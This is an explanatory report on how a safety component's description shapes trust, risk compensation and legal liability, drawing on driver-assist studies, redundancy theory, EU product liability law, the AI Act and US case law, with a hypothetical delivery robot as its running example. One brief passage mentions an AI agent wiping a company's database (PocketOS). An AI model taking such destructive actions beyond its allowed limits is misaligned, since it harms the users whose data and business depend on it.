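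According to InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*, 48 per cent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and 27 per cent for Cadillac's "Super Cruise". With about 800 answers per name, chance can't plausibly explain the 15-point gap between the first two. The ranking also had little to do with what the systems could do. Super Cruise had the lowest figure, although Cadillac had designed it for hands-free driving on certain motorways, with a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.

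Six per cent thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems. These small numbers may matter more than the 48 per cent, because falling asleep removes a layer of protection that a driver with both hands in their lap can still provide.

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* concludes that drivers take the name Autopilot to mean they can turn their thoughts and eyes elsewhere. The survey supports this only as a claim about first impressions, because it asked the general public for opinions by telephone and did not measure behaviour. Most respondents had probably never used the system they heard about, whereas owners have driven the car, seen its warnings and perhaps read the manual.

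For the same reason, the survey isn't a test of disclaimers, although the Institute's president used it as one. In Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019), he says that Tesla's manual clearly describes the steering function as a "hands-on feature", but that the message hasn't reached everybody. No doubt it hasn't reached people who have never opened the manual. To find out whether the message works on people who have read it, researchers would need to compare owners who had read the manual with owners who hadn't.

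### What drivers do with better brakes

Most studies of behaviour concern equipment that drivers can feel working. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They had clear advantages on test tracks. A Munich study provides unusually strong evidence for this field because researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. From 1981 to 1983, the two groups had different types of accidents but about the same number overall.

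*Improved safety through improved technical measures* presents the study as a test of risk homeostasis, the theory that people aim for a certain level of risk and will take more risks to offset any safety a device adds. The researchers used data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986 to identify six ways drivers compensated. For instance, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how safe they were under certain conditions.

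The result fits the theory but doesn't establish it. The researchers collected the behavioural data after the accident data, so the six mechanisms are explanations of the earlier result that nobody saw at work. Anti-lock brakes might also prevent fewer accidents in traffic than on a test track, even if nobody drives differently, because some drivers don't press the pedal hard enough to benefit. Taxi drivers may compensate more than most people because they earn more by arriving sooner.

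For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire on arrival. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front at an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 for the others, which is about 13 metres closer at 80 kilometres an hour. The researchers found no difference in speed, though heavy traffic may have kept drivers from going as fast as they liked. The brakes were not assigned at random, so drivers who chose anti-lock brakes may have differed in other ways.

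A study of American drivers found a similar result. Purdue News reports that Mannering and colleagues followed drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992, when airbags were spreading quickly, and concluded that riskier driving was enough to cancel the modest technical benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. Their conclusion is harder to accept for airbags, because many other studies have found that airbags substantially reduce drivers' deaths.

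Automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves crashes into the vehicle ahead, is the clearest counterexample. The difference may arise because drivers can feel anti-lock brakes at every hard stop and learn how much they allow, whereas many drivers will hardly ever see the automatic system act. They know it mainly from its description, as the supervisor knows the stop unit, and the description hasn't made them careless enough to lose the benefit. But these drivers still do the ordinary braking themselves, and a safeguard that appears to take over the whole job could have a larger effect on behaviour.

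### Organisations as users

Companies also respond to what they believe about their safeguards, usually over years. The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, describes a "fallacy" in defence in depth. People can drive through Paris in the rush hour because they see the effect of each slip immediately and correct it. In a plant with many layers, a single slip, such as a technician leaving a valve shut or a lever down, usually has no visible effect, and production continues.

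Such faults accumulate. Suppose three independent layers each fail unnoticed once a year. If each fault lasts two months, each layer is out of action a sixth of the time, and all three are out together for 1/216 of the time, or about 40 hours a year. If somebody finds each fault within a week, that falls to about four minutes a year. Halving the number of faults would help as much as halving their duration, but Rasmussen expects more from finding hidden faults sooner than from trying to prevent them, because people in a working organisation have to experiment and adapt, so mistakes will continue.

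*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) concludes that layers of defence are likely to decay systematically wherever pressure on costs dominates. Managers looking for savings can see the cost of testing a layer but not the safety margin they lose by skipping the test. A successful safety programme also produces few visible results, which makes it an early candidate for cuts. One of the paper's cases is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's stability, the berths, the schedule and the passengers had each made decisions that seemed reasonable locally, but none of them could see how many of the other defences were already gone.

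Buncefield and the Deepwater Horizon fit this account well, but like Zeebrugge they were picked because they ended in disaster. Rasmussen himself cites field studies by Rochlin and colleagues of American aircraft carriers, where redundancy seems to have worked. During intense flying operations, crew members' duties overlapped enough for them to catch each other's mistakes. The researchers credited constant learning, which rapid staff turnover helped. Redundancy may have worked better on the carriers because sailors could see a colleague's mistake at once, whereas a dead battery in a control pod gives no sign.

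Rasmussen also expected people to use up any extra safety margin by adapting to it. The figures for emergency braking show that this is too pessimistic as a general rule.

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that an extra layer can make a system less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) concerns proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan describes three ways this could backfire. Any new guard might be working for the terrorists, guards may make less effort if they believe others will do the job, and people who feel better protected may take more risks.

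A company that tells a remote supervisor they are one layer among several is describing defence in depth accurately, but it may also be giving them a reason to leave the problem to someone else. The supervisor might try harder if told that nobody else will stop the robot.

How much this matters depends on how quickly people slacken. In a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that nobody had public data on this, and that the result changes completely with the assumption. Let $e$ be the chance that each of $n$ guards succeeds in stopping an attack. If the guards act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

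$$E = 1 - (1 - e)^n$$

In Sagan's example, one guard alone succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance of success by 15 percentage points. In Bunn's alternatives, each additional guard instead multiplies that chance by 0.85 or 0.95.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
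| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With six guards, protection is either zero or nearly complete. Bunn finds the zero figure implausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think guards stop trying once there are six. He adds that guards might try harder in a larger group. Some guards at American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned.

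Formal models can show what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but not whether they are true. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. Traitors among the guards could make the system less safe, and slackening effort made it less efficient and worsened the problem of traitors. Overconfidence alone didn't make the system backfire, but Ghaffarzadegan explains that it allowed a traitor to do more damage. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model, shows that free-riding alone can make a more redundant team less reliable. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to check what happens to people's effort when a company adds a layer, but not to expect that the layer will do harm.

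### Do disclaimers work?

Suppliers worried about over-reliance usually add a sentence saying what the component can't do. Experiments with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, suggest that this isn't enough. In 1995, Nilsson had drivers in a simulator approach a stationary queue, which the system wasn't designed to handle. Drivers using the system knew about its limits, but they reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it. They seemed to have trouble recognising when they were in a situation they had heard about.

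Other experiments with the same kind of system found that drivers reacted more slowly or not at all. Stanton and colleagues (1997) made the system fail, and four of their twelve drivers ran into the car ahead. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) put 18 drivers on a closed track and asked them to press the brake whenever the car in front showed its brake lights. With cruise control on, the drivers were about a third less likely to press the brake within a safe time.

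These experiments measured behaviour, but the samples were small and the systems are now decades old. Nilsson's result shows that a person can know a limit in general and still miss the moment when it applies. Lee and See describe this gap in specificity, and a sentence in a manual can do little to close it. Nilsson's result doesn't show that the information was useless, because drivers who knew nothing about the limits might have done even worse.

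AI products have the same difficulty. A notice that an assistant can make mistakes applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which one to check. A request for permission comes at the right moment, but Anthropic's paid testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. That experiment didn't compare different ways of describing the safeguards, so it doesn't show whether people check less carefully when they know an automatic classifier is checking too.

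### Making a limit felt

A designer can build a limit into the way people use the system instead of telling them about it. The usual methods work differently, and not all of them affect trust.

Driver monitoring, such as the camera and chime that Uber introduced after the crash in Tempe, makes looking away unpleasant without changing drivers' opinion of the car. The chime also reminds drivers at the right moment, which a manual can't do. But the camera only detects where their eyes are pointing, so the system misses a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

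A forced pause requires even less of the user. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect protects customers who have never read about it, and it would protect them equally well if the website described it differently or not at all. Such a delay works only where waiting is harmless, so it could not be used on a brake.

Visible tests come closest to changing what people believe. The robot's builder could let each new supervisor watch the stop unit brake for a standing dummy and then drive on towards an arm lying on the pavement below the laser beam. The builder could then repeat the lesson by planting faults during ordinary shifts, so supervisors don't have to wait 50 years for a failure. Bunn recommends mock attacks for guards at nuclear sites, where such exercises had already exposed weaknesses. But the guards know when an exercise is taking place, so it is less likely to reveal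 slackness than other weaknesses.

The same approach suits organisations. Rasmussen thought the most promising way to manage risk was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people working near them and let them practise there. If managers see every morning which layers are out of service and how often the stop unit has acted, they don't need to assume the plant is safe because a month passed without incident.

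People may also treat a visible boundary as a target. If the safety case allows two stops a year for each robot, developers who can see the count may speed up the planner until the count reaches two. Rasmussen accepted that people would work closer to a boundary they could see, but thought this might still be safer than a large hidden margin that shrinks unpredictably. That seems right if the boundary is accurate and crossing it slightly does no harm. The number of stops allowed for the robot is based on uncertain failure probabilities, so the company should set the alarm well below it.

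Good evidence on how the description of a safeguard changes trust over time is hard to find. Kraus et al. (2019) write in *The more you know* that research on the psychological processes that lead to calibrated trust is rather scarce.

### Choosing the words

None of these studies told one group that a component was the final safeguard and another that the same component was a backup, then recorded what each group did. The naming survey varied the wording but measured only opinions, and the brake studies measured how people behaved with different equipment. Any claim that one term is safer than the other is therefore an extrapolation.

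The evidence does favour doing without either word as a summary. A name can create a strong impression that has little to do with the product, and later corrections may not come to mind when people need them. It is better to tell each person which danger the component covers and what remains for that person to do. For the delivery robot, that could look like this:

- For the supervisor: "The stop unit brakes for upright objects within one metre in front. It does not look behind the robot or detect someone lying on the ground. You are expected to stop the robot in those cases if you have time."
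- For the technician: "The robot must not drive while this unit is out of service."
- For the planner's developers: "Count every stop by this unit as an error by the planner."

The last two instructions apply whether the unit is the final safeguard or one layer of several, so nobody has to work out from a label what to do. The builder can also enforce the technician's rule by designing the robot not to start unless the rule has been followed.

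A company could compare the two labels without much difficulty by giving new supervisors identical training except for one sentence about the stop unit, then planting a fault late in a shift and recording who reacts. If supervisors missed 10 per cent of faults under one description and 20 per cent under the other, about 200 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Few robot companies employ that many supervisors, so several would have to pool their results or test each person more than once. They should also record how often supervisors override the unit when it was right to stop, because a description may reduce over-reliance by making supervisors too reluctant to rely on the unit.

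## What does European law demand of a product meant to prevent harm?

A maker's description of a safeguard also counts in court under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaced the European Union's 1985 rules on liability for defective products. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December). Injured people have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so a filter on an AI agent's commands comes under the same rules as an emergency stop button.

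### Is every missed demand a defect?

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances. The article lists some of them, such as the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and the other products people are likely to use with it. The last item on the list is new. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", the court must also consider "any failure" to fulfil that purpose.

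Without this item, safety components would be hard to fit into product liability, which covers whether a product is safe and leaves whether it works to the sales contract. A smoke alarm that stays silent is dangerous because it doesn't work, unlike a toaster that doesn't toast, which is useless but harmless. The makers of TCAS argued in Spain that a failed safeguard is at worst useless, but the new wording makes that argument hard to sustain in Europe.

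The delivery robot's stop unit is clearly meant to prevent harm, while the robot as a whole is meant to deliver parcels. The new item therefore applies most directly to the supplier's stop unit, although the robot's builder is liable for that unit too.

On a wide reading, every missed demand is a defect, because the words "any failure" make no exception for failures that are rare or expensive to prevent. In the earlier example, the stop units in a fleet of 2,000 robots miss 40 demands a year. All 40 would be defects, even if every unit performed exactly as specified in its data sheet. The supplier would be liable for the four or so that ended in a collision.

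That has a policy rationale. A pedestrian can't insure against one supplier's failure rate, but the supplier can insure itself and add the cost to the price of every unit. The German law professor Gerhard Wagner (2024) traces this idea of spreading risk to the American judge Roger Traynor, and writes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that it deeply influenced the official in charge of drafting the 1985 directive.

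On a narrow reading, the failure is only one circumstance among several. Article 7 supports this reading because it lists the failure among the things to take into account. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, use the same language about a smoke alarm that fails, as does the German government's explanation of its own bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4297*).

Wagner's general account of defects also fits the narrow reading. He argues that nobody is entitled to maximum safety, because it is unworkable across the range of products on the market. A court judging a design therefore has to compare the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a stop unit that misses 1 demand in 1,000 costs €200 more than one that misses 1 in 100. Fitting the better unit to 2,000 robots would cost an extra €400,000 and prevent about 18 collisions over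 five years, or roughly €22,000 per collision prevented. On this test, the cheaper unit looks defective if a typical collision does more harm than that, but not if it does much less.

The narrow reading is better. Automatic emergency braking prevents only about half of crashes into the vehicle ahead, and on the wide reading it would be defective in nearly all the others. Car makers would then have a reason to leave out a safeguard that saves lives. But the failure must still count towards a finding of defect, or the new item would be pointless. A reasonable middle course is to require the maker to explain why the product failed to prevent the harm.

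In many accidents the choice of reading makes no difference. If the stop unit fails because of a bad solder joint, it departs from its maker's specification, and Wagner explains that this is enough for a manufacturing defect. The choice matters when the unit works as designed but fails to detect a man in black trousers. In that case, the answer may vary by country. Germany's highest civil court weighs risks against benefits in design cases, while France's has refused to do so for medicines. No court can have ruled on the new item yet, because it doesn't apply to anything sold before 9 December 2026.

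### What a description can change

Even on the wide reading, a court has to decide what the product's purpose was. If the manual states that the stop unit brakes for upright objects within one metre in front, failing to brake for a hand on the ground is not obviously a failure of that purpose. Calling the unit "only a backup" would help the supplier less, because a backup is still meant to stop the robot before it hits someone.

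However, a product's description has only a limited effect. The recitals refer to the safety that the public at large may expect, and under them a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

People on a pavement haven't read the stop unit's manual, and they can reasonably expect a robot not to drive over someone who has fallen. The robot may therefore be defective even if the stop unit it depends on is sound within its stated limits. An accurate, narrow description of the unit moves liability from its supplier to the robot's builder without reducing the victim's claim. Exaggerated claims can hurt the firm that makes them, because a phrase such as "final safeguard" or "constantly monitored" is part of the product's presentation and may raise the level of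 safety that people are entitled to expect.

The evidence in a court case is also likely to cover all three roles of a safety component. Once a claim is plausible, Article 9 of the directive requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could well include the safety case. The victim's lawyer could then compare the reliability the builder counted on with what the builder told the public. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.

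A court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. It must do the same if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions, but even on the narrow reading, a supplier whose unit did not react to a pedestrian in plain view may have to prove that the unit was not defective.

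### Who pays

Under Article 8, the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for damage caused by a defective component that it built in. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the defective component made the whole product defective. Wagner adds that component manufacturers are responsible for their own part, including its interaction with the finished product, but not for parts that others made. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer.

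When several firms are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. A victim with a loss of €40,000 can claim all of it from any one of them, and that firm can then try to recover a share from the others under national law.

The builder may agree by contract to waive its right to recover compensation from a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. The EU's usual limit is fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting partner and linked companies. The waiver binds only the two firms, so the victim can still claim from the supplier. A three-person company that sells pedestrian-detection software to a large robot builder would therefore be wise to ask for the waiver and also to insure itself.

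Under Article 11, a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. Any manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though member states may withdraw this defence for certain products. Another defence applies when complying with the law caused the defect. The TCAS makers successfully defended their algorithms for much the same reason, since those algorithms were prescribed.

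A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is much weaker for software than for hardware, because it isn't available if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A builder that revises its robot's planner every few weeks therefore can't rely on the robot's safety when it was sold.

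Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. If the victim was partly at fault, a court may reduce the award or refuse it. Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude liability to the victim, though the supplier and the builder can agree between themselves who ultimately bears the loss.

### Three accidents with the delivery robot

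Suppose the robot knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist and loses €40,000 in earnings and medical costs. The builder sold the robot to a delivery company, which employs the remote supervisor.

| What went wrong | Builder | Supplier of the stop unit | Delivery company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop unit fails | Liable for the whole loss | Liable for the whole loss if the unit was defective | Liable only under national law |
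| The builder blocks the unit's sensor | Liable for the whole loss | Probably not liable if its instructions were clear | Liable only under national law |
| The supervisor ignores an alarm | Liable for the whole loss if the robot was defective | Liable only if the unit was defective | Probably liable under national law |

A relay in the stop unit was faulty when it left the factory, so the unit detects the pedestrian but doesn't cut the drive. The pedestrian can claim from the builder, the supplier or both. Claiming from the builder is simpler, because the pedestrian doesn't have to work out which of the robot's layers should have acted. If the builder pays the €40,000, it can try to recover the money from the supplier, but it bears the loss if the supplier is insolvent.

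The supplier has a stronger defence if the relay was sound at first and wore out after three years. It can then argue that the defect probably didn't exist when the relay was sold, although the pedestrian may answer that a safety relay should last longer or that the manual should have required a replacement. If the relay worked and the robot slid on ice, the fault lies in the brakes or in how fast the robot was allowed to drive. The builder decided both, so the supplier should owe nothing.

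**The builder blocks the scanner.** To carry larger parcels, the builder adds a rail that hides part of the scanner's view, and the robot hits someone approaching from that side. The robot is defective, so the builder is liable. The supplier should not be, because the scanner has nothing wrong with it. If a court disagreed because the scanner had failed to protect the person, the supplier could still rely on the defence that the robot's design was to blame.

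But the supplier has to prove that defence, and its own manual may undermine it. Under Article 7, installation instructions and the foreseeable effects of other products help determine whether the unit was defective. If the manual didn't specify the clear view that the scanner needs, the pedestrian could argue that the unit was unsafe in itself. The instructions for the switch at Buncefield had a similar flaw, describing a critical padlock as a security measure. A unit that keeps operating with its window covered may also be defective if a cheap self-check would have revealed the problem. The directive does not explain how the defence works when both the unit and the robot's design are at fault, so a careful supplier wouldn't rely on it for a foreseeable installation mistake.

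**The supervisor ignores an alarm.** The stop unit detects that it has broken down and alerts the supervisor, who is looking at another screen and does nothing. The robot carries on driving. If the robot was defective, the builder owes the full €40,000, because the supervisor's failure is a third party's omission, which doesn't reduce the builder's liability. The TCAS maker from Arizona, by contrast, had its damages halved because of air traffic control's mistakes. The pedestrian may also have a claim against the delivery company under national law, usually for negligence.

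The builder's best defence is that the robot wasn't defective, because supervision was part of its design and the alarm gave the supervisor plenty of time to act. That could succeed against a danger that develops slowly, but it is a weak defence for a robot that could have stopped when its stop unit failed. The recitals treat lapses of concentration as foreseeable, so a builder who relies on a person's constant attention can't argue that inattention was unforeseeable. If the court still found no defect, the pedestrian would have no claim under the directive and would have to sue the delivery company.

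Builders that run their own robots still count as manufacturers, because the directive covers firms that make a product for their own use. A court might class the remote supervision as a "related service", a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions. The builder would then be liable for defects in the supervision as if it were a component. But the examples in the recitals are all automated, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, so a person watching a screen doesn't easily fit the definition.

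The pedestrian's own behaviour could change the result in all three accidents. If the pedestrian stepped in front of the robot while typing a message, a court could assign them a quarter of the blame and award €30,000.

### Losses and software outside the directive

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for the defective product itself, property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. They also can't claim for a purely financial loss, an invasion of privacy or discrimination on its own. If the robot runs into a cyclist outside a café, the cyclist can claim for the injury and the bicycle, but the café can't claim for its broken tables.

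These limits matter most for AI agents. PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data was used for business. Its customers' lost bookings would mostly have been financial losses, which the directive doesn't cover. It also doesn't cover a payment to a fraudster, even if a filter sold to prevent such payments let it through. But a family could claim the cost of restoring their photographs if an agent wiped the only copy.

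The rule is less clear for data with mixed uses. The recitals exclude data used professionally "even if not exclusively so", but the Vienna law professor Christiane Wendehorst (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, advised the German parliament to go by the data's main use.

Victims may still have other claims. The German government expects fault-based claims under its civil code to matter mainly for losses of this kind, such as damage to business property. Wendehorst points out that German courts can ease or even reverse the burden of proof in these cases, so the result may resemble product liability. Wagner sees no good reason to treat businesses differently.

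The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. If the robot's builder takes a free obstacle detector from such a repository and the detector is defective, the builder is liable and the volunteers who wrote it are not. The exemption ends when developers charge for the software. It can also end when they collect personal data in return, unless they use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

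### Safety components in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The liability directive applies after someone has been hurt. Two EU regulations impose duties on makers beforehand, and both use the term "safety component".

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) defines a safety component more narrowly. It must be a physical or digital part, including software, that is intended to fulfil a safety function and that its maker sells separately. Its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The delivery robot's stop unit meets this definition, because the robot could drive without it, but the planner doesn't. If the robot's builder made the stop unit and never sold it separately, the unit would be part of the machine.

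The maker of a safety component must assess its risks, document the design, provide instructions and declare that the component meets the regulation's requirements. As adopted in 2023, the regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The regulation was set to apply from January 2027.

The AI Act originally defined a safety component more broadly, as a part that fulfils a safety function or any part whose failure endangers people or property. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new wording ties a safety function to "an intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety". According to a European Parliament summary, the definition should include only AI systems likely to harm people or property.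 SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions an exemption where a failure creates no risk to health or safety.

The robot's planner is harder to classify under this test than the stop unit, because the builder intended it for navigation, not protection, but its failures endanger people. Makers can influence the classification, since a system's intended purpose under the Act depends partly on its instructions and advertising. A firm that advertises its planner as a safety feature may bring it within the definition.

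An AI safety component counts as high-risk if it belongs to a product for which certain EU laws require an outside assessment. Its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, a year later than planned. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* also gives the 2028 date for the narrower definition of a safety component.

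Machinery seems set to come mainly under its own regulation. Orrick describes machinery being moved from one part of an AI Act annex to another, which reduces the number of duties that apply, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus also amended the Machinery Regulation. In practice, robot builders will then need to know which AI requirements the Commission adds under machinery law.

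These duties also affect liability. If a product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. The recitals include products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. But the breach must be relevant to the harm, so in Wagner's example, a car that breaks emission limits isn't defective for the purposes of a traffic accident.

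A supplier that meets the rules can still face a claim. Wagner doubts that the compliance defence protects every product that satisfies safety law, particularly since many of the AI Act's requirements are general and procedural. For example, a supplier could keep perfect documentation for a stop unit that too often fails to detect pedestrians.

### How far the member states have got

Member states must turn the liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany also belongs among the finished states. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German law appeared in the official gazette on 27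 October and takes effect on 9 December. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

The national laws won't be identical, even though the directive is meant to prevent states from being stricter or more lenient. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found diverging interpretations in the drafts available in June. Eversheds Sutherland report, for instance, that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty a victim must face before a court presumes a defect. German courts will be able to order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence even if they aren't being sued. A stop unit's supplier might therefore have to produce its test records in a case against the builder alone.

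In a country that misses the deadline, a pedestrian can't enforce the directive against a private company. Judges there have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. The pedestrian would still have much of the protection described above, because the 1985 directive already made the builder and the component maker jointly liable, ruled out reductions for a third party's act and prohibited exclusion clauses. The old rules lack the item on protective purpose, the clear inclusion of software and the new help with evidence. These gaps may matter little to the victim of a mechanical fault, but they could decide the case of someone hit because a learned detector failed to recognise a person.

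## How do United States courts divide liability among layers?

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, so lawsuits over the same robot accident can have different outcomes in Florida and California. Judges use the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, as a common reference, and many states have adopted parts of them. The Restatements have no equivalent of the EU's provision on products whose purpose is to prevent damage, so a claim over a failed safeguard has to fit a more general rule. The same description of a safeguard can help its supplier under one rule and hurt it under another.

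### Sound parts in unsafe products

A company that sells a part is not normally responsible for what somebody else builds with it. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability (1998), the supplier is liable if the part was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

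The Supreme Court of New Jersey applied this idea to missing safeguards in *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996). Scalding water overflowed from a tank in a coffee factory and burned a worker. The tank's maker had followed the owner's specifications, and the tank was harmless until somebody connected it to the rest of the system. The court held that the maker didn't have to add the safety devices that the finished system needed.

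By the same reasoning, the supplier of the delivery robot's stop unit should not be liable if the robot reverses into a toddler, because the unit was meant to detect only what is in front of the robot. Giving technical advice about the unit wouldn't usually make the supplier liable either. But if the supplier's engineers helped design the robot's protection and told the builder that it needed no second sensor, a court could find that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the unit into the robot.

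Calling the unit one layer among several helps the supplier here, because it leaves the choice of the other layers to the builder. That description doesn't help if the unit misses an upright pedestrian inside its own zone, since the unit itself may then be defective. Calling the unit the final safeguard is riskier for the supplier, because the builder can say it left out other layers on the supplier's advice.

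New York has a related rule for optional safeguards. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus company's yard. The maker had offered a backup alarm, but the company had declined it because of the noise and told its drivers to use the horn. New York's highest court ruled for the maker because the buyer knew about the alarm and could judge better than the maker whether its yard needed one. A supplier that sells a cheap and an expensive stop unit would want a record that the builder understood what the cheap one misses.

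### Warnings about the other layers

A manufacturer can be liable for an inadequate warning even when its design was safe. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a new 17-year-old employee at a grocery shop caught his hand in a Hobart meat grinder after the shop's staff had removed its safety guard. Under New York law, he could not claim that the design was defective because the guard had been removed, but the state's highest court held that Hobart could still be liable for not warning people against using the grinder without it. A jury assigned 5 per cent of the blame to Hobart and 95 per cent to the shop, and a later jury found the employee one third responsible for his own injury.

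Hobart argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. The federal appeals court answered that people can also learn from a warning that a guard exists, so they don't have to accept the danger. For a safety component, information about other available protection is often more useful than a warning about the danger itself. From the warning "This unit is one layer of protection", a builder learns that something else is needed, but not what. A supplier that knows enough to write that warning will probably have to say which dangers the other layers must cover.

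The US Supreme Court went further in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), where manufacturers had delivered ship equipment without the asbestos parts it needed to work. The court held that a manufacturer must warn about the combination if its product requires the other part, it has reason to know that the combination is dangerous, and users are unlikely to realise this. The ruling covers only maritime law, and many state courts are more protective of suppliers.

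### Promises about safety

The classic American misrepresentation case, *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932), concerned a safety component, the windscreen. Ford had claimed in its sales literature that its windscreens would not shatter "under the hardest impact", but a pebble broke one and the driver lost an eye to a piece of glass. The Supreme Court of Washington let him sue Ford, although he had bought the car from a dealer, because he had relied on the claim and could not check it.

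Section 402B of the Restatement (Second) later turned this into a general rule. A seller who misstates an important fact about a product to the public is liable for the resulting injury, even if the seller believed the statement and took care. The rule does not cover mere praise. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a golf training device whose packaging said "Completely safe ball will not hit player" injured a boy when the ball hit him in the head. California's Supreme Court treated the words as a statement of fact rather than praise.

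Calling a component the "final safeguard" is closer to a factual claim about safety than to sales praise, at least if the buyer reasonably takes it to mean that no other protection is needed. Calling it "one layer among several" promises very little, so it leaves little for the seller to misstate. Lawsuits based on such statements are weakest on reliance, because the person a robot hits has usually not read its brochure. Courts disagree about whether the driver's or operator's reliance is enough, and cases about Tesla's Autopilot have been decided both ways.

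### Crash protection that fails

Seat belts, airbags and strong roofs protect people once a collision happens. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), after a head-on crash drove a steering column into a driver's head, a federal appeals court held that carmakers must design for collisions because collisions are foreseeable. It rejected the argument that they had no such duty. The maker is liable for the part of the injury that a reasonable design would have prevented. If a crash would have caused $100,000 of harm with a working airbag and caused $500,000 without one, the maker is liable for $400,000. States disagree about who has to prove the $100,000, which matters greatly because that figure depends on a hypothetical crash.

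The maker may also be able to cite its other layers in its defence. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a door latch gave way and the driver was thrown out and killed. He was drunk and had used neither the seat belt nor the door lock. California's Supreme Court held that the jury should judge the car's safety design as a whole, including the belt and the lock. This approach helps makers that provide several layers, though some states don't let a jury hear that a victim wasn't wearing a seat belt.

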